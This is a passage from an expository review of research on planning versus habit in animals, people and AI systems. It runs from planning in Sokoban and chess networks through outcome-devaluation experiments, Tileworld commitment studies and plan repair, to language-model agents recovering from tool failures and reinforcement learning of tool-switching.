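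All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In tests that compared models of different sizes, planning was generally stronger in the larger ones, so current models may plan further ahead without writing anything down.

### Local rules and look-ahead

The Sokoban network can be planning even though it is built from local heuristics, since programmed search also consists of simple steps that a computer repeats many times. Each of the network's kernels looks at a small patch of the board, and a rule such as "if a route heading right has reached the square on the left, extend it to this one" is as simple as a reflex. But unlike a reflex, which responds to the present situation, these rules work on moves that the agent has not yet made.

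Being able to predict an agent's future actions cannot settle whether it plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict what comes next from a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. It is better evidence if the agent performs better with extra time, because an agent with fixed reflexes and no memory would respond to the same board in the same way however long it waited. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a DRC network solves 4.7% more levels if it sees the opening position ten times before it moves.

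The wall test separates the two readings most clearly. An obstacle at the end of a possible route changed the route several squares away, and blocking the signal from the obstacle left the bad route in place. The rhyme experiments include no comparable test. They show that a word chosen early can shape a line, but not that the model compares possible lines and rejects one because of where it leads.

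Heuristics can also override look-ahead within a single network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the chess network Leela Chess Zero when it chooses moves without its usual search program. Earlier work had shown that the network represents the player's move after next, and that this influences its choice. The researchers worked out which move the network would play if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the network's final choice was a different, usually quieter move. Its look-ahead still worked in these positions, but its later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it found the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

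## When planning is worth its cost, and how plans become habits

Planning takes time, and each extra step an agent looks ahead multiplies the work. An agent can avoid nearly all of this work by repeating what worked before, so planning is worthwhile only when old solutions often fail. If a plan keeps working, the agent can learn through practice to replace it with a stored response.

### A prey that plans and a prey that repeats

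*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) compared the two approaches in a simulated chase. The prey had to cross a 15 × 15 grid to reach safety while a predator, on average 1.5 times as fast, chased it. The predator headed straight for the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved more or less at random.

The planning prey had a map and an accurate model of how the predator moved. Before each step, it simulated its own possible moves and the predator's likely responses. The most thorough planner simulated 5,000 states per step, which let it look about six moves ahead, although safety was at least 14 moves away. The habitual prey used routes on which this planner had survived. It picked one at the start, favouring those that had worked well for it before, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

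In the first experiment the grid was empty, as a rough model of open water, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often and gained more from simulating extra states. Yet the habitual prey survived about as often as the best planner at every visual range. Nearly all successful routes ran along the edges of the grid, so a route found by planning usually worked again, and the prey could reuse it without planning each time.

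In the second experiment, the prey could see any distance, but obstacles blocked its view and path. Mugan and MacIver generated 20 random grids at each of ten levels of clutter. They measured clutter as entropy, which the table here shows as the share of blocked squares.

| Blocked squares | Successful routes | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 5% | Much alike | No significant difference |
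| About 8% to 15% | Varied | Planning better |
| About 19% to 32% | Much alike | No significant difference |

With few obstacles, the edges were still the best way across, and with many, there was little choice of route. With a moderate number, open ground alternated with cover, and the best route depended on where the predator went. Prey that planned hid behind obstacles and drew the predator away from their path. This required good sight. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's view to five squares or fewer in the grids with the most varied routes, planners often lost track of the predator, so they did no better than habitual prey with unlimited sight.

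Even in the middle range, the prey did not have to plan all the time. A hybrid prey followed stored routes through poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when it entered well-connected areas, where many routes met. It survived about as often as a prey that planned at every step.

The comparison probably understates how well habits can work. The habitual prey followed a fixed route, whereas a learned response can depend on what the agent senses. A rule such as "when the predator appears, move behind the nearest obstacle" might have done better. The planner also had a correct model of the predator and lost no time while planning. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became more valuable when vertebrates moved onto land about 380 million years ago, because animals can see roughly 100 times as far in air as in water. Their simulations make this plausible but cannot show that planning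 evolved this way.

### Testing for a habit

As long as nothing changes, an animal acting from habit can behave exactly like one that pursues a goal. In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test that separates the two, called outcome devaluation. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

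1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it is full, or gives it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

In the last step, the lever delivers no food, so that the rat cannot learn from the test itself that pressing now brings something unpleasant. To press less, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that it no longer wants them. If it presses as much as before, psychologists call the pressing a habit.

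A rat that has just eaten might also press less because it is full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a way to rule this out. Before one test, the experimenters fed each mouse the flavour it had been earning, and before another they fed it a different flavour. After limited training, the mice pressed less when they had filled up on the flavour the lever used to deliver than when they had filled up on the other one.

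Adams and Dickinson found that moderately trained rats pressed less for food that had lost its value, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. But long training does not always have this effect. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed. These rats stayed sensitive to the food's value after extended training, and their goal-directed control seemed to grow stronger with time.

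### Stored values and looking ahead

Reinforcement learning offers an explanation of how practice could produce habits. In model-free learning, an agent stores a single number for an action's value, based on how much reward has followed the action in the past. An agent with a world model can instead work out the value when it needs it, by predicting what the action leads to and how good that is.

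Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a chest with 10 coins or right to a chest with 5, and the owner refills both chests every night. After many visits, the agent's stored values are 10 for left and 5 for right. One night it sees the owner put only 2 coins in the left chest. If it looks ahead, it predicts 2 coins on the left and 5 on the right, and goes right the next morning.

If it relies on stored values, it goes left, because it changes the value of going left only after doing so. A common learning rule moves the stored value part of the way towards the reward the agent receives:

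new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

With α = 0.5, the first trip after the change lowers the value of going left from 10 to 6, which is still more than the 5 for going right. The second trip lowers it to 4, and on the third day the agent goes right. By then it has missed out on 6 coins. The delay can be longer if the choice comes several steps before the reward, because the agent usually updates the value of an early action from the stored value of the next situation, so a change in the reward may take several trips to affect the first choice.

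Devaluation works the same way. A rat that relies on a stored value for pressing the lever will keep pressing after the food is devalued, because the stored value contains no information about which food it stands for.

### Which estimate takes control

Looking ahead is much more flexible than using stored values, so an agent needs some reason to use stored values at all. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain makes estimates both ways, computes the uncertainty of each, and acts on the less uncertain one.

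Early in training, looking ahead works better than relying on stored values. As soon as a rat learns that food has arrived in the tray, it can use this to value every action that leads there, whereas stored values for earlier actions update slowly. Both estimates improve with experience, but a brain cannot search every possible future, so it has to take shortcuts. Daw and colleagues assume that these shortcuts add some error at every step of the search, however much training the animal has had, while reading out a stored value adds no such error.

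Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stored values have an uncertainty of 0.009 after long training. Looking ahead has an uncertainty of 0.003 from limited experience, plus 0.004 for each step to the reward. Reaching into the food tray is one step from the reward, so looking ahead has an uncertainty of 0.007 and controls the action. Pressing the lever is two steps away, so looking ahead has an uncertainty of 0.011. The stored value therefore controls the pressing, which becomes a habit.

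The rat experiments fit this pattern. Some evidence, which Daw and colleagues regard as less convincing, indicates that rats stay sensitive to devaluation when they reach into the tray, even after their lever pressing is no longer sensitive to it. Rats that can take two actions, each for a different food, also stay sensitive after long training. In the model, this is because they have less experience of each action, and stored values need more experience than looking ahead does.

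Studies of rats with brain damage suggest that the two systems are at least partly separate. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn to press the lever fairly normally but do not form the habit. Rats with damage to certain parts of the prefrontal cortex ignore devaluation even after only moderate training.

The model explains a varied set of results with one principle, but its explanation of why habits form depends heavily on the assumed error per step. Daw and colleagues also aimed to reproduce the pattern of results rather than the exact rates of pressing. A rival model, in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, compares the accuracy gained by looking ahead with the time it takes. In that model, an animal might act from habit even when thinking would give a better answer, because the improvement would be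 too small to justify the delay.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

If practice alone shifts control from planning to stored values, people should form habits in the laboratory too. Before 2018, only one experiment had shown this. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two kinds of snack, then eat one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day.

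De Wit and colleagues then published five experiments, from two laboratories that had been working independently, that failed to show that longer practice makes habits stronger. In one experiment, people avoided a mild shock to either wrist by pressing a pedal on the same side. One group practised with each warning signal twice, and another 33 times. The experimenters then unplugged the electrode on one wrist in plain view and checked whether people still pressed that pedal. The other experiments used unpleasant noises, points and snacks, with up to three days of practice, and two of them closely followed Tricomi's design. People sometimes responded for outcomes that had lost their value, but longer practice did not increase this in any of the experiments.

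Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also failed. The researchers noticed that most people in both groups kept pressing for the devalued snack, and concluded that one day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money, so that pressing for the devalued outcome cost participants something.

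Of the 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behaviour. The other 36 changed less and rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant, so some of them had probably misunderstood the instructions. Continued pressing is evidence of a habit only if the devaluation has worked, because a person who presses for something they still want is pursuing a goal. Three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day, and a larger share of the people who trained for three days clearly changed their behaviour.

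People may also have habits that they can override when they have time to think. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised about 4,000 times over four days, the other about 40 times. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. When people had to respond quickly, the well-practised group pressed the old keys more often than the less-practised group. When people had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

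This shows that an old response can persist beneath a new one, but swapping keys does not make an outcome less valuable. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reports that these two kinds of test give divergent results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a third kind, in which responding starts to prevent a reward that it used to produce. Again, longer training did not lead to detectable habits.

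The most encouraging result is from *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, in which people who trained for longer on a game on their own phones did become less sensitive to devaluation. However, those who engaged most with the game tended to remain goal-directed, even though they practised more and received more rewards. Habits in daily life may take longer to form than most experiments allow. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254 days. The laboratory failures are therefore evidence against the idea that a few days of repetition reliably produce habits in people, but not against habits in general.

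### Networks that imitate their own search

Engineers make the same trade deliberately when they train a network to reproduce the results of a slow search. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call their method expert iteration and test it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones.

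The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which Mugan and MacIver's prey also used. It plays out thousands of simulated games from the current position, returns more often to moves that have led to wins, and finally picks the move it has tried most. Training then goes round a loop:

1. The network plays against itself, which produces a supply of positions.
2. The search works out what to play in each position.
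3. The network learns to predict the result of the search.
4. The search uses the new network's predictions to decide which moves to explore first, which makes it stronger, and the loop starts again.

The network plays better if it learns how the search divided its simulated games among the possible moves, not just which move the search picked. If the search spent 52% of its games on one move and 47% on another, both are probably good, and training on these proportions penalizes the network only slightly for confusing the two. In Hex, this made the network about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games against a network that learned only the chosen moves.

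After training on about 400,000 positions, the network roughly matched the search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games, even though the search ran 10,000 simulated games before every move and the network ran none. Search was still useful, though. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, it won 97% of its games against the unguided search. Doubling the number of simulated games without the network's help gave a win rate of only 56%.

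AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learns in a similar way. It starts with only the rules, and its network learns to predict both the moves its search selects and the winner of the game.

Anthony and colleagues compare the network to fast, intuitive thinking and the search to slow, deliberate reasoning, a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized. *Learning to Play* (2026) draws the same parallel but notes that nobody knows how similar the human and artificial processes are. Expert iteration differs in at least one way from Daw and colleagues' account of habits. Its network copies the results of looking ahead, whereas the rat's stored values come from the rewards it receives and would form even if it never looked ahead.

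A copied response goes out of date just as a stored value does. Suppose the rules of Hex changed so that the player who connects their two sides loses. The network would keep making the old winning moves until it had trained on new games. A search given the new rules could change its play immediately because it would simulate games under them.

The network's old preferences would mislead the search only briefly. Anthony and colleagues add a bonus of 100 × *p*/(*n* + 1) to each move's score, where *p* is the probability the network gives the move and *n* is the number of times the search has tried it. A move the network strongly favours, with *p* = 0.9, starts with a bonus of 90, while an untried move with *p* = 0.01 has a bonus of 1. If every simulated game that begins with the favoured move now ends in defeat, its bonus falls to 1 after about 90 of the 10,000 available simulated games, and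 the search turns to the other move. Another part of the formula, omitted here, encourages exploration and would make the switch happen sooner.

A search like AlphaZero's would recover more slowly. It usually stops before the end of a simulated game and uses the network's estimate of who is winning, which would also be wrong under the new rules. Looking ahead protects an agent from a change only if its world model includes the change and its search does not rely on outdated stored values.

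### Learned behaviour that becomes innate

Over many generations, a response that animals used to learn can become innate. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and it is now called the Baldwin effect. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour are more likely to survive, and selection then favours those of their descendants that need to learn less of it. This does not require parents to pass on what they have learned.

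Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated the effect in a 1987 paper, *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. They simulated 1,000 animals, each with a brain of 20 switches. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations was useful. Without learning, an animal with 19 correct switches would do no better than one with none, so selection could not favor animals that were closer to the right combination.

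In the simulation, each animal's genes could set a switch correctly, set it wrongly or leave it undecided. At the start, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were undecided. During its life, every animal made up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided switches and stopped if it found the useful combination. Its fitness was

1 + 19*n*/1000

where *n* is the number of guesses it had left. Animals with higher fitness had more offspring, who inherited their parents' genes but not the settings their parents had guessed.

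An animal with one wrong gene could never succeed, and only about three in every 1,000 animals started without any, but those few could now do better than the rest. An animal with ten correct switches and ten undecided ones has 1,024 combinations to guess from, and its average fitness is about 8. With five undecided switches, it usually needs only a few dozen guesses, and its average fitness is about 19.4. If all 20 are innately correct, its fitness is 20. Learning therefore lets selection favor animals that are closer to the solution, instead of only those born with all 20 switches correct.

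In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the wrong genes soon died out and the correct ones became common, but many switches stayed undecided because an animal that can learn the last few settings quickly gains very little fitness from being born with them. Some innate reflexes may have begun as learned behaviour and become genetically fixed in this way. The simulation also depended on the useful combination staying the same from one generation to the next. If it had kept changing, a gene that set a switch correctly for the parents could have prevented their offspring from finding the new combination, and selection would have favoured animals that left their switches undecided.

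## Keeping, repairing or abandoning a plan during execution

Habits and innate responses suit conditions that stay the same. Plans are easier to change, but they can go out of date while the agent is carrying them out. Someone may move a tool, a step may fail, or a better option may turn up. A contingency plan has branches for the events its planner foresaw. To handle anything else, the agent has to compare what it observes with what it expected, decide whether the difference matters, and then continue, repair the plan or make a new one. AI researchers call the checking part of this process "execution monitoring".

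### Finding the step that a surprise breaks

Most surprises leave a plan intact. Suppose an agent has to fetch a vase from the locked chest in the study. It plans to take the key from a hook in the hall, walk to the study, unlock the chest with the key and lift out the vase. If somebody switches on a radio on the way, the agent's prediction of the scene was wrong, but every remaining step will still work. The agent can't unlock the chest as planned, though, if somebody takes the key out of its hand.

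An agent can tell whether a change affects the rest of its plan if the plan records what each step depends on. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes SHOPFIXER, a program that records these dependencies as causal links. Each link names a fact, the earlier step that makes it true and the later step that needs it. For example, a link can record that "take key" makes "key in hand" true and that "turn key" needs it. If the key leaves the agent's hand, the program looks up the links for "key in hand" and finds the first remaining step that needs it. If no remaining step needs it, the agent carries on with the plan.

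SHOPFIXER repairs hierarchical plans, which divide large tasks into smaller ones. For example, "open the chest" divides into taking the key, walking to the chest and turning the key. When the program finds the first broken step, it moves up to the task that contains this step and restarts its search there, from the agent's current state. The steps already taken stay in the plan because the agent cannot undo them.

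SHOPFIXER sometimes repairs a plan that still works. If a step needs either the front door or the back door to be open, and both are, the program may record a link to only one of them. When that door closes, the program treats the step as broken. Goldman and colleagues accepted such false alarms because an exact check could take far longer.

Checking causal links also doesn't detect lucky changes that make a step unnecessary. If a helper has already opened the chest, every link is intact, so the agent will still turn the key in the open lock. PLANEX would skip that step because it checks its triangle table from the bottom up.

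### The case for commitment

Even when a plan still works, a different one might be better. An agent could reconsider its plan after every surprise, but deliberation takes time. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from this limit. An agent with unlimited computing power could compare all its options at every moment, but the longer a real agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its reasoning.

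They argue that plans are useful partly because they limit deliberation. A woman who has decided to attend a meeting no longer has to weigh everything else she could do at that hour. She only has to work out how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss it and make other arrangements on the assumption that she will be there. But her plan saves her this effort only if it is fairly stable. If she reconsidered it whenever something happened, she would have as much to think about as before.

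Bratman and colleagues also want plans to be partial, because nobody knows enough to settle every detail in advance. Someone can decide to buy a book without deciding how to pay for it. She can then plan to spend all her cash at lunch, because she can still buy the book with a card. If she had already decided to pay cash for the book, the two plans would conflict.

One proposed agent design has a compatibility filter, which discards new options that conflict with the current plan. A filter override lets through conflicting options that meet a preset condition, such as a sign of danger or an unusually large reward. The agent then deliberates about these options and may still keep its plan.

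In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. His example is a traveller who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. The traveller reconsiders the plan by comparing the two events, and revises it only if the concert seems better. Revising the plan also involves cancelling the New York hotel.

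An override can fail in two ways. It can let through an option that the agent then rejects, which wastes time, or block an option that the agent would have chosen. Suppose an agent meets 20 surprises during a task and needs a minute to deliberate about each. Only one would lead to a better plan, which would save ten minutes. Deliberating about all 20 takes ten minutes more than it saves. If an override lets through only four surprises, including the one that leads to the better plan, the agent saves six minutes overall.

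The override has to take much less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Cariani points out that it must therefore be an imperfect guide to what the agent would decide, since a perfect guide would make deliberation unnecessary. Bratman and colleagues left open which conditions should trigger the override, and according to Cariani most later researchers avoided the question. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in one respect that the agent can check with almost no effort.

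### Commitment in the Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, presented a simulated world for testing the hypothesis that how much commitment an agent needs depends on its environment. The agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and earns points by bringing tiles to holes. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets, so a hole may vanish while the agent is on its way there.

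Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to vary how often the agent reconsidered its plan and how fast the world changed. Their bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while their cautious agents reconsidered after every step. (Huang and colleagues used the same two words for how far an agent plans beyond what it has seen.) Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. In fast-changing worlds, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed sooner when a plan had become pointless.

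Pollack (not the philosopher John Pollock) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Her agent had more to think about, because it also had to keep itself fueled and earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to a hole's. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination, or 7,854 runs in all. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, a tick being the time the agent takes to move one square. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to deliberate whenever it perceived a change.

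The table compares these two agents' scores at seven of the 11 rates. The *t* value is the difference between their average scores divided by the uncertainty in that difference, so a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | *t* value | Did the most committed agent score reliably higher? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | No |
| 5 | 3.15 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.73 | Yes |
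| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 30 | 4.91 | Yes |
| 50 | 2.26 | Yes |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | No |

The advantage followed a similar pattern, rising to a peak and then falling. Pollack explains this by two losses that grow as the world speeds up. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them all, so filtering saves little. As changes become more frequent, time spent deliberating does more harm. But the agent can also complete only a small share of the available tasks in a fast world, so it loses more when it ignores a good new option. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything.

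Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack never found that the less committed agent did better on average. This may be because her agents used the original filter with its override, an idea Kinny and Georgeff had modified. She also found that more commitment stopped helping beyond a certain point. Both experiments support Bratman's argument that an agent can gain by ignoring some of what it notices, but the best degree of commitment depends on how long deliberation takes, which the experimenters set in the Tileworld.

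### Repairing a plan or starting again

Once an agent has decided that its plan must change, it can repair the plan or discard it and plan again from its present state. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that modifying a plan is as hard as making a new one in the worst case, even though most of the plan already exists. A program that could efficiently modify any plan could also plan efficiently from scratch by starting with an empty plan. Both problems are PSPACE-complete when actions have predictable results.

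Repairing a plan can be harder than making a new one if the agent must keep as many old steps as possible. Nebel and Koehler found planning problems that can be solved in polynomial time but whose corresponding repair problems are NP-complete, so every known repair method can take exponential time. Similarly, a courier with limited fuel can easily find the shortest route home, but finding a route home that keeps as many of the day's planned stops as possible, in any order, is related to the travelling salesman problem.

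Repairing a plan can be as hard as planning from scratch, even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. Deciding which steps to keep before filling the gaps doesn't avoid this difficulty, because finding the largest reusable part of the old plan is also as hard as planning. Nebel and Koehler therefore advise against keeping as much of the old plan as possible merely to save effort, and recommend it only when there is another reason to preserve its steps, such as earlier commitments.

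In practice, repair often saves time. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) adapted an existing planner, LPG, to start from the old plan, and compared this with planning from scratch. Repair could produce a new plan faster, and the new plan was closer to the old one, a property they called stability.

A simple way to measure stability is to count the actions that appear in only the old plan or only the new one. If a repair replaces one step of a ten-step plan, this distance is 2, because it removes one action and adds another. A fresh plan with eight entirely different steps is shorter, but its distance from the old plan is 18. People who work alongside an agent may prefer the repaired plan, even though it is longer. Goldman and colleagues note that radical changes in response to trivial upsets confuse users.

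Fox and colleagues' method could adapt a plan to a changed goal, but it could handle a disturbance only in the starting state, before the agent began to act. Goldman and colleagues extended LPG's repair method to disturbances in the middle of a plan and tested it alongside SHOPFIXER on more than 700 problems in three domains. Repair again took less computation and changed less of the plan. They also measured stability by how much space is saved when the old and new plans are compressed together rather than separately. By this measure, pushing a box through one door is similar to pushing it through another, while a simple count of changed actions treats the two as completely different.

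These experiments are compatible with Nebel and Koehler's proofs, which concern the worst case. The proofs' most negative results apply to programs that must keep as much of the old plan as possible, but a practical program can keep whatever helps and drop the rest. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) still cites the 2006 result as the basic argument for repair in settings such as warehouses and military operations, where other agents disrupt a plan.

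The choice should also depend on how much of the plan is damaged. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) expresses this as a threshold. Let *d* be the damaged share of the plan, from 0 to 1. The value of repairing, *U*_R(*d*), falls as the damage grows, while replanning has a fixed value *U*_P and giving up has a fixed value *W*. The agent should choose the option with the highest value.

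Suppose an intact plan is worth 10, and repairing a damaged one reduces that value by 8*d*, where *d* is the fraction of the plan that is damaged. If replanning reduces the value by 4, to 6, the agent should repair the plan when less than half of it is damaged and replan otherwise. Now suppose giving up is worth 7, perhaps because the agent has another task waiting. Replanning is then never the best choice. The agent should repair the plan if *d* is below 0.375 and otherwise abandon it, and perhaps the goal too.

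### Language-model agents whose tools fail

A language-model agent usually finds out that a step has failed by reading an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials of agents in simulated environments where some tools returned an explicit error and others returned a well-formed but wrong result. Whether the agents detected a fault depended on whether they received an error message. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before acting, noticed fewer faults than otherwise similar models without that training. They took more action but recovered no more often overall. An agent cannot begin to repair its plan unless it compares the result with what it expected, however well it reasons afterwards.

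An agent that receives an explicit error must still decide what to do next. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) made tools fail while agents carried out set tasks in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. It checked the files and records the agents left behind instead of relying on their reports. In one test, agents given guidance on recovery reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs (84%), compared with 142 of 192 (74%) for agents given only neutral feedback.

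That guidance was a revision of earlier advice, which did not help and may have done harm. In a comparison of 1,944 planned runs, the earlier advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0 and +1.06 percentage points in three conditions. The revised version helped the older, smaller model GPT-4o mini, but the newer models Sol and Claude already completed every recoverable case. The instructions also supplied the text the agents had to write, so these figures measure how well agents carry out a known procedure after a fault, not how well they would devise a new one.

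Measuring only final success also misses how much effort an agent wasted. *When Tools Fail* (2026) therefore compares the number of tool calls an agent makes after a fault with the minimum needed to complete the task.

### How many failures should change an agent's mind

An agent often cannot tell why a step failed. When a key does not open a chest, the agent should try again if the key has jammed, but not if the lock has changed. The right response depends on how common each cause is. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a world in which these frequencies are known, so that they could calculate the right response and compare it with what trained agents do.

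The agent plays short text games. It stands in a room where one to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit. Two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside each obstacle. The agent wins if it clears the obstacles and leaves within a limited number of steps.

In the normal version of the world, the key opens the chest on 80% of tries and the hammer does nothing. In the changed version, the key never works and the hammer does. The agent cannot see which version it is in, and every failure produces the same message, "nothing". The tests used nine such pairings of an obstacle and its usual tool, and the games included another 30 as filler.

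Let *v* be the probability that the lock has changed before the agent tries anything. If it has changed, *k* failures in a row are certain. If it hasn't, each try fails with probability 0.2, so *k* failures have probability 0.2ᵏ. The two ways of seeing *k* failures therefore have probabilities *v* and (1 − *v*)0.2ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed is the first of these as a share of the total:

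π(*k*) = *v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*)0.2ᵏ)

With *v* = 0.05, the probability that the lock has changed is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.19), or 21%, after one failure. A second failure raises it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.038), or 57%, and a third to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0076), or 87%. The odds of a changed lock start at 1 to 19, and each failure multiplies them by five, because a failure is five times as likely with a changed lock as with a normal one. After three failures, the odds are 125 to 19.

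The agent also needs to know how sure it must be before it switches. If it has one try left, the key will work with probability 0.8(1 − π), since the lock must be normal and the key must not jam. The hammer will work with probability π. Switching is better when

π > 0.8(1 − π), so 1.8π > 0.8, so π > 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44

After one failure, with π at 21%, the key has a 63% chance of working and the hammer 21%. After two failures, the key has a 35% chance and the hammer 57%. The agent should therefore try the key twice and then switch to the hammer. The threshold for switching is below one half because the key may fail again even if the lock is normal.

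This calculation applies to a last try. With two tries left, the agent could use each tool once, and the order would not affect its chance of success. The researchers therefore set step limits that often left the agent only one try.

### Training turns hedging into decisions

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a scripted player, so the models learned only from these games. Most of their experiments used a model with 10.7 million parameters. The player tried the usual tool first and, after *k* failures, switched with probability π(*k*). At 57% certainty, for example, it used the hammer 57% of the time.

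The models learned to hedge in almost exactly the same way. But hedging wins fewer games than always choosing the tool more likely to win. After two failures with *v* = 0.05, an agent that always uses the hammer wins 57% of the time, while one that uses the hammer 57% of the time and the key otherwise wins about 47%.

The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning. One might expect this to make an agent more stubborn, because most winning games are ones where the key worked. Instead, the models moved towards the better bet in both directions:

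| Situation | Probability that the lock has changed | Choice of hammer before RL | Choice of hammer after RL | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 5%, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| *v* = 5%, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| *v* = 30%, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

On new problems, RL closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the original models and the best possible policy. The models' choices no longer matched the true probabilities, because the reward depended on winning rather than hedging accurately.

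### When the right action is rare

In those games, the scripted player had often switched from the key to the hammer at the right moment. The researchers next made this switch rare by taking most games from a player that kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to win during RL. They tested seven levels of rarity. Among decisions made after two failures in the training games, one in 23 was a switch to the hammer at the most frequent level, and one in 23,000 at the rarest. They ran RL 30 times at each level, for 210 runs in total.

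At the most frequent level, 21 of the 30 runs learned to switch. At the three rarest levels, where the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, none of the 90 runs did. RL even reduced the small probability that the models had assigned to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

The training method explains why. The models made several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in a group of four wins, the average is 0.25. The winner scores +0.75 and each loser scores −0.25, so the winner's actions become more likely and the losers' actions less likely. If all four win or all four lose, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The model can therefore learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt picks up the hammer in time and wins. When that almost never happens, the model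 learns mostly from normal locks, where using the key wins and using the hammer fails.

Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine test obstacles, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 learned to switch on some but not all. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned to try the other tool whenever the usual one failed, regardless of the obstacle. The researchers did not examine the models' internal activity to confirm this.

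### Counting the groups that succeed

The researchers could estimate before RL began which runs would learn the switch. For each problem *i* in a run, they calculated *q*ᵢ, the chance that one attempt by the original model would switch at the right time and win. A group of *N* attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − *q*ᵢ)ᴺ. Adding this up over every group in the run gives *D*, the expected number of successful groups. The chance that the run learns the switch is then roughly

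*P* = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ *D*))

The chance is about even when *D* is 35, one in ten when *D* is 10, and nine in ten when *D* is 80.

This count explains why large groups did worse on the same budget. All the standard runs made 102,400 attempts. In this table, 5% of the locks have changed, and each attempt at a changed lock has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of producing a winning switch. Every row therefore has the same expected number of winning switches, about 102, but when groups are larger, more of these switches fall in the same group, where a second one adds little.

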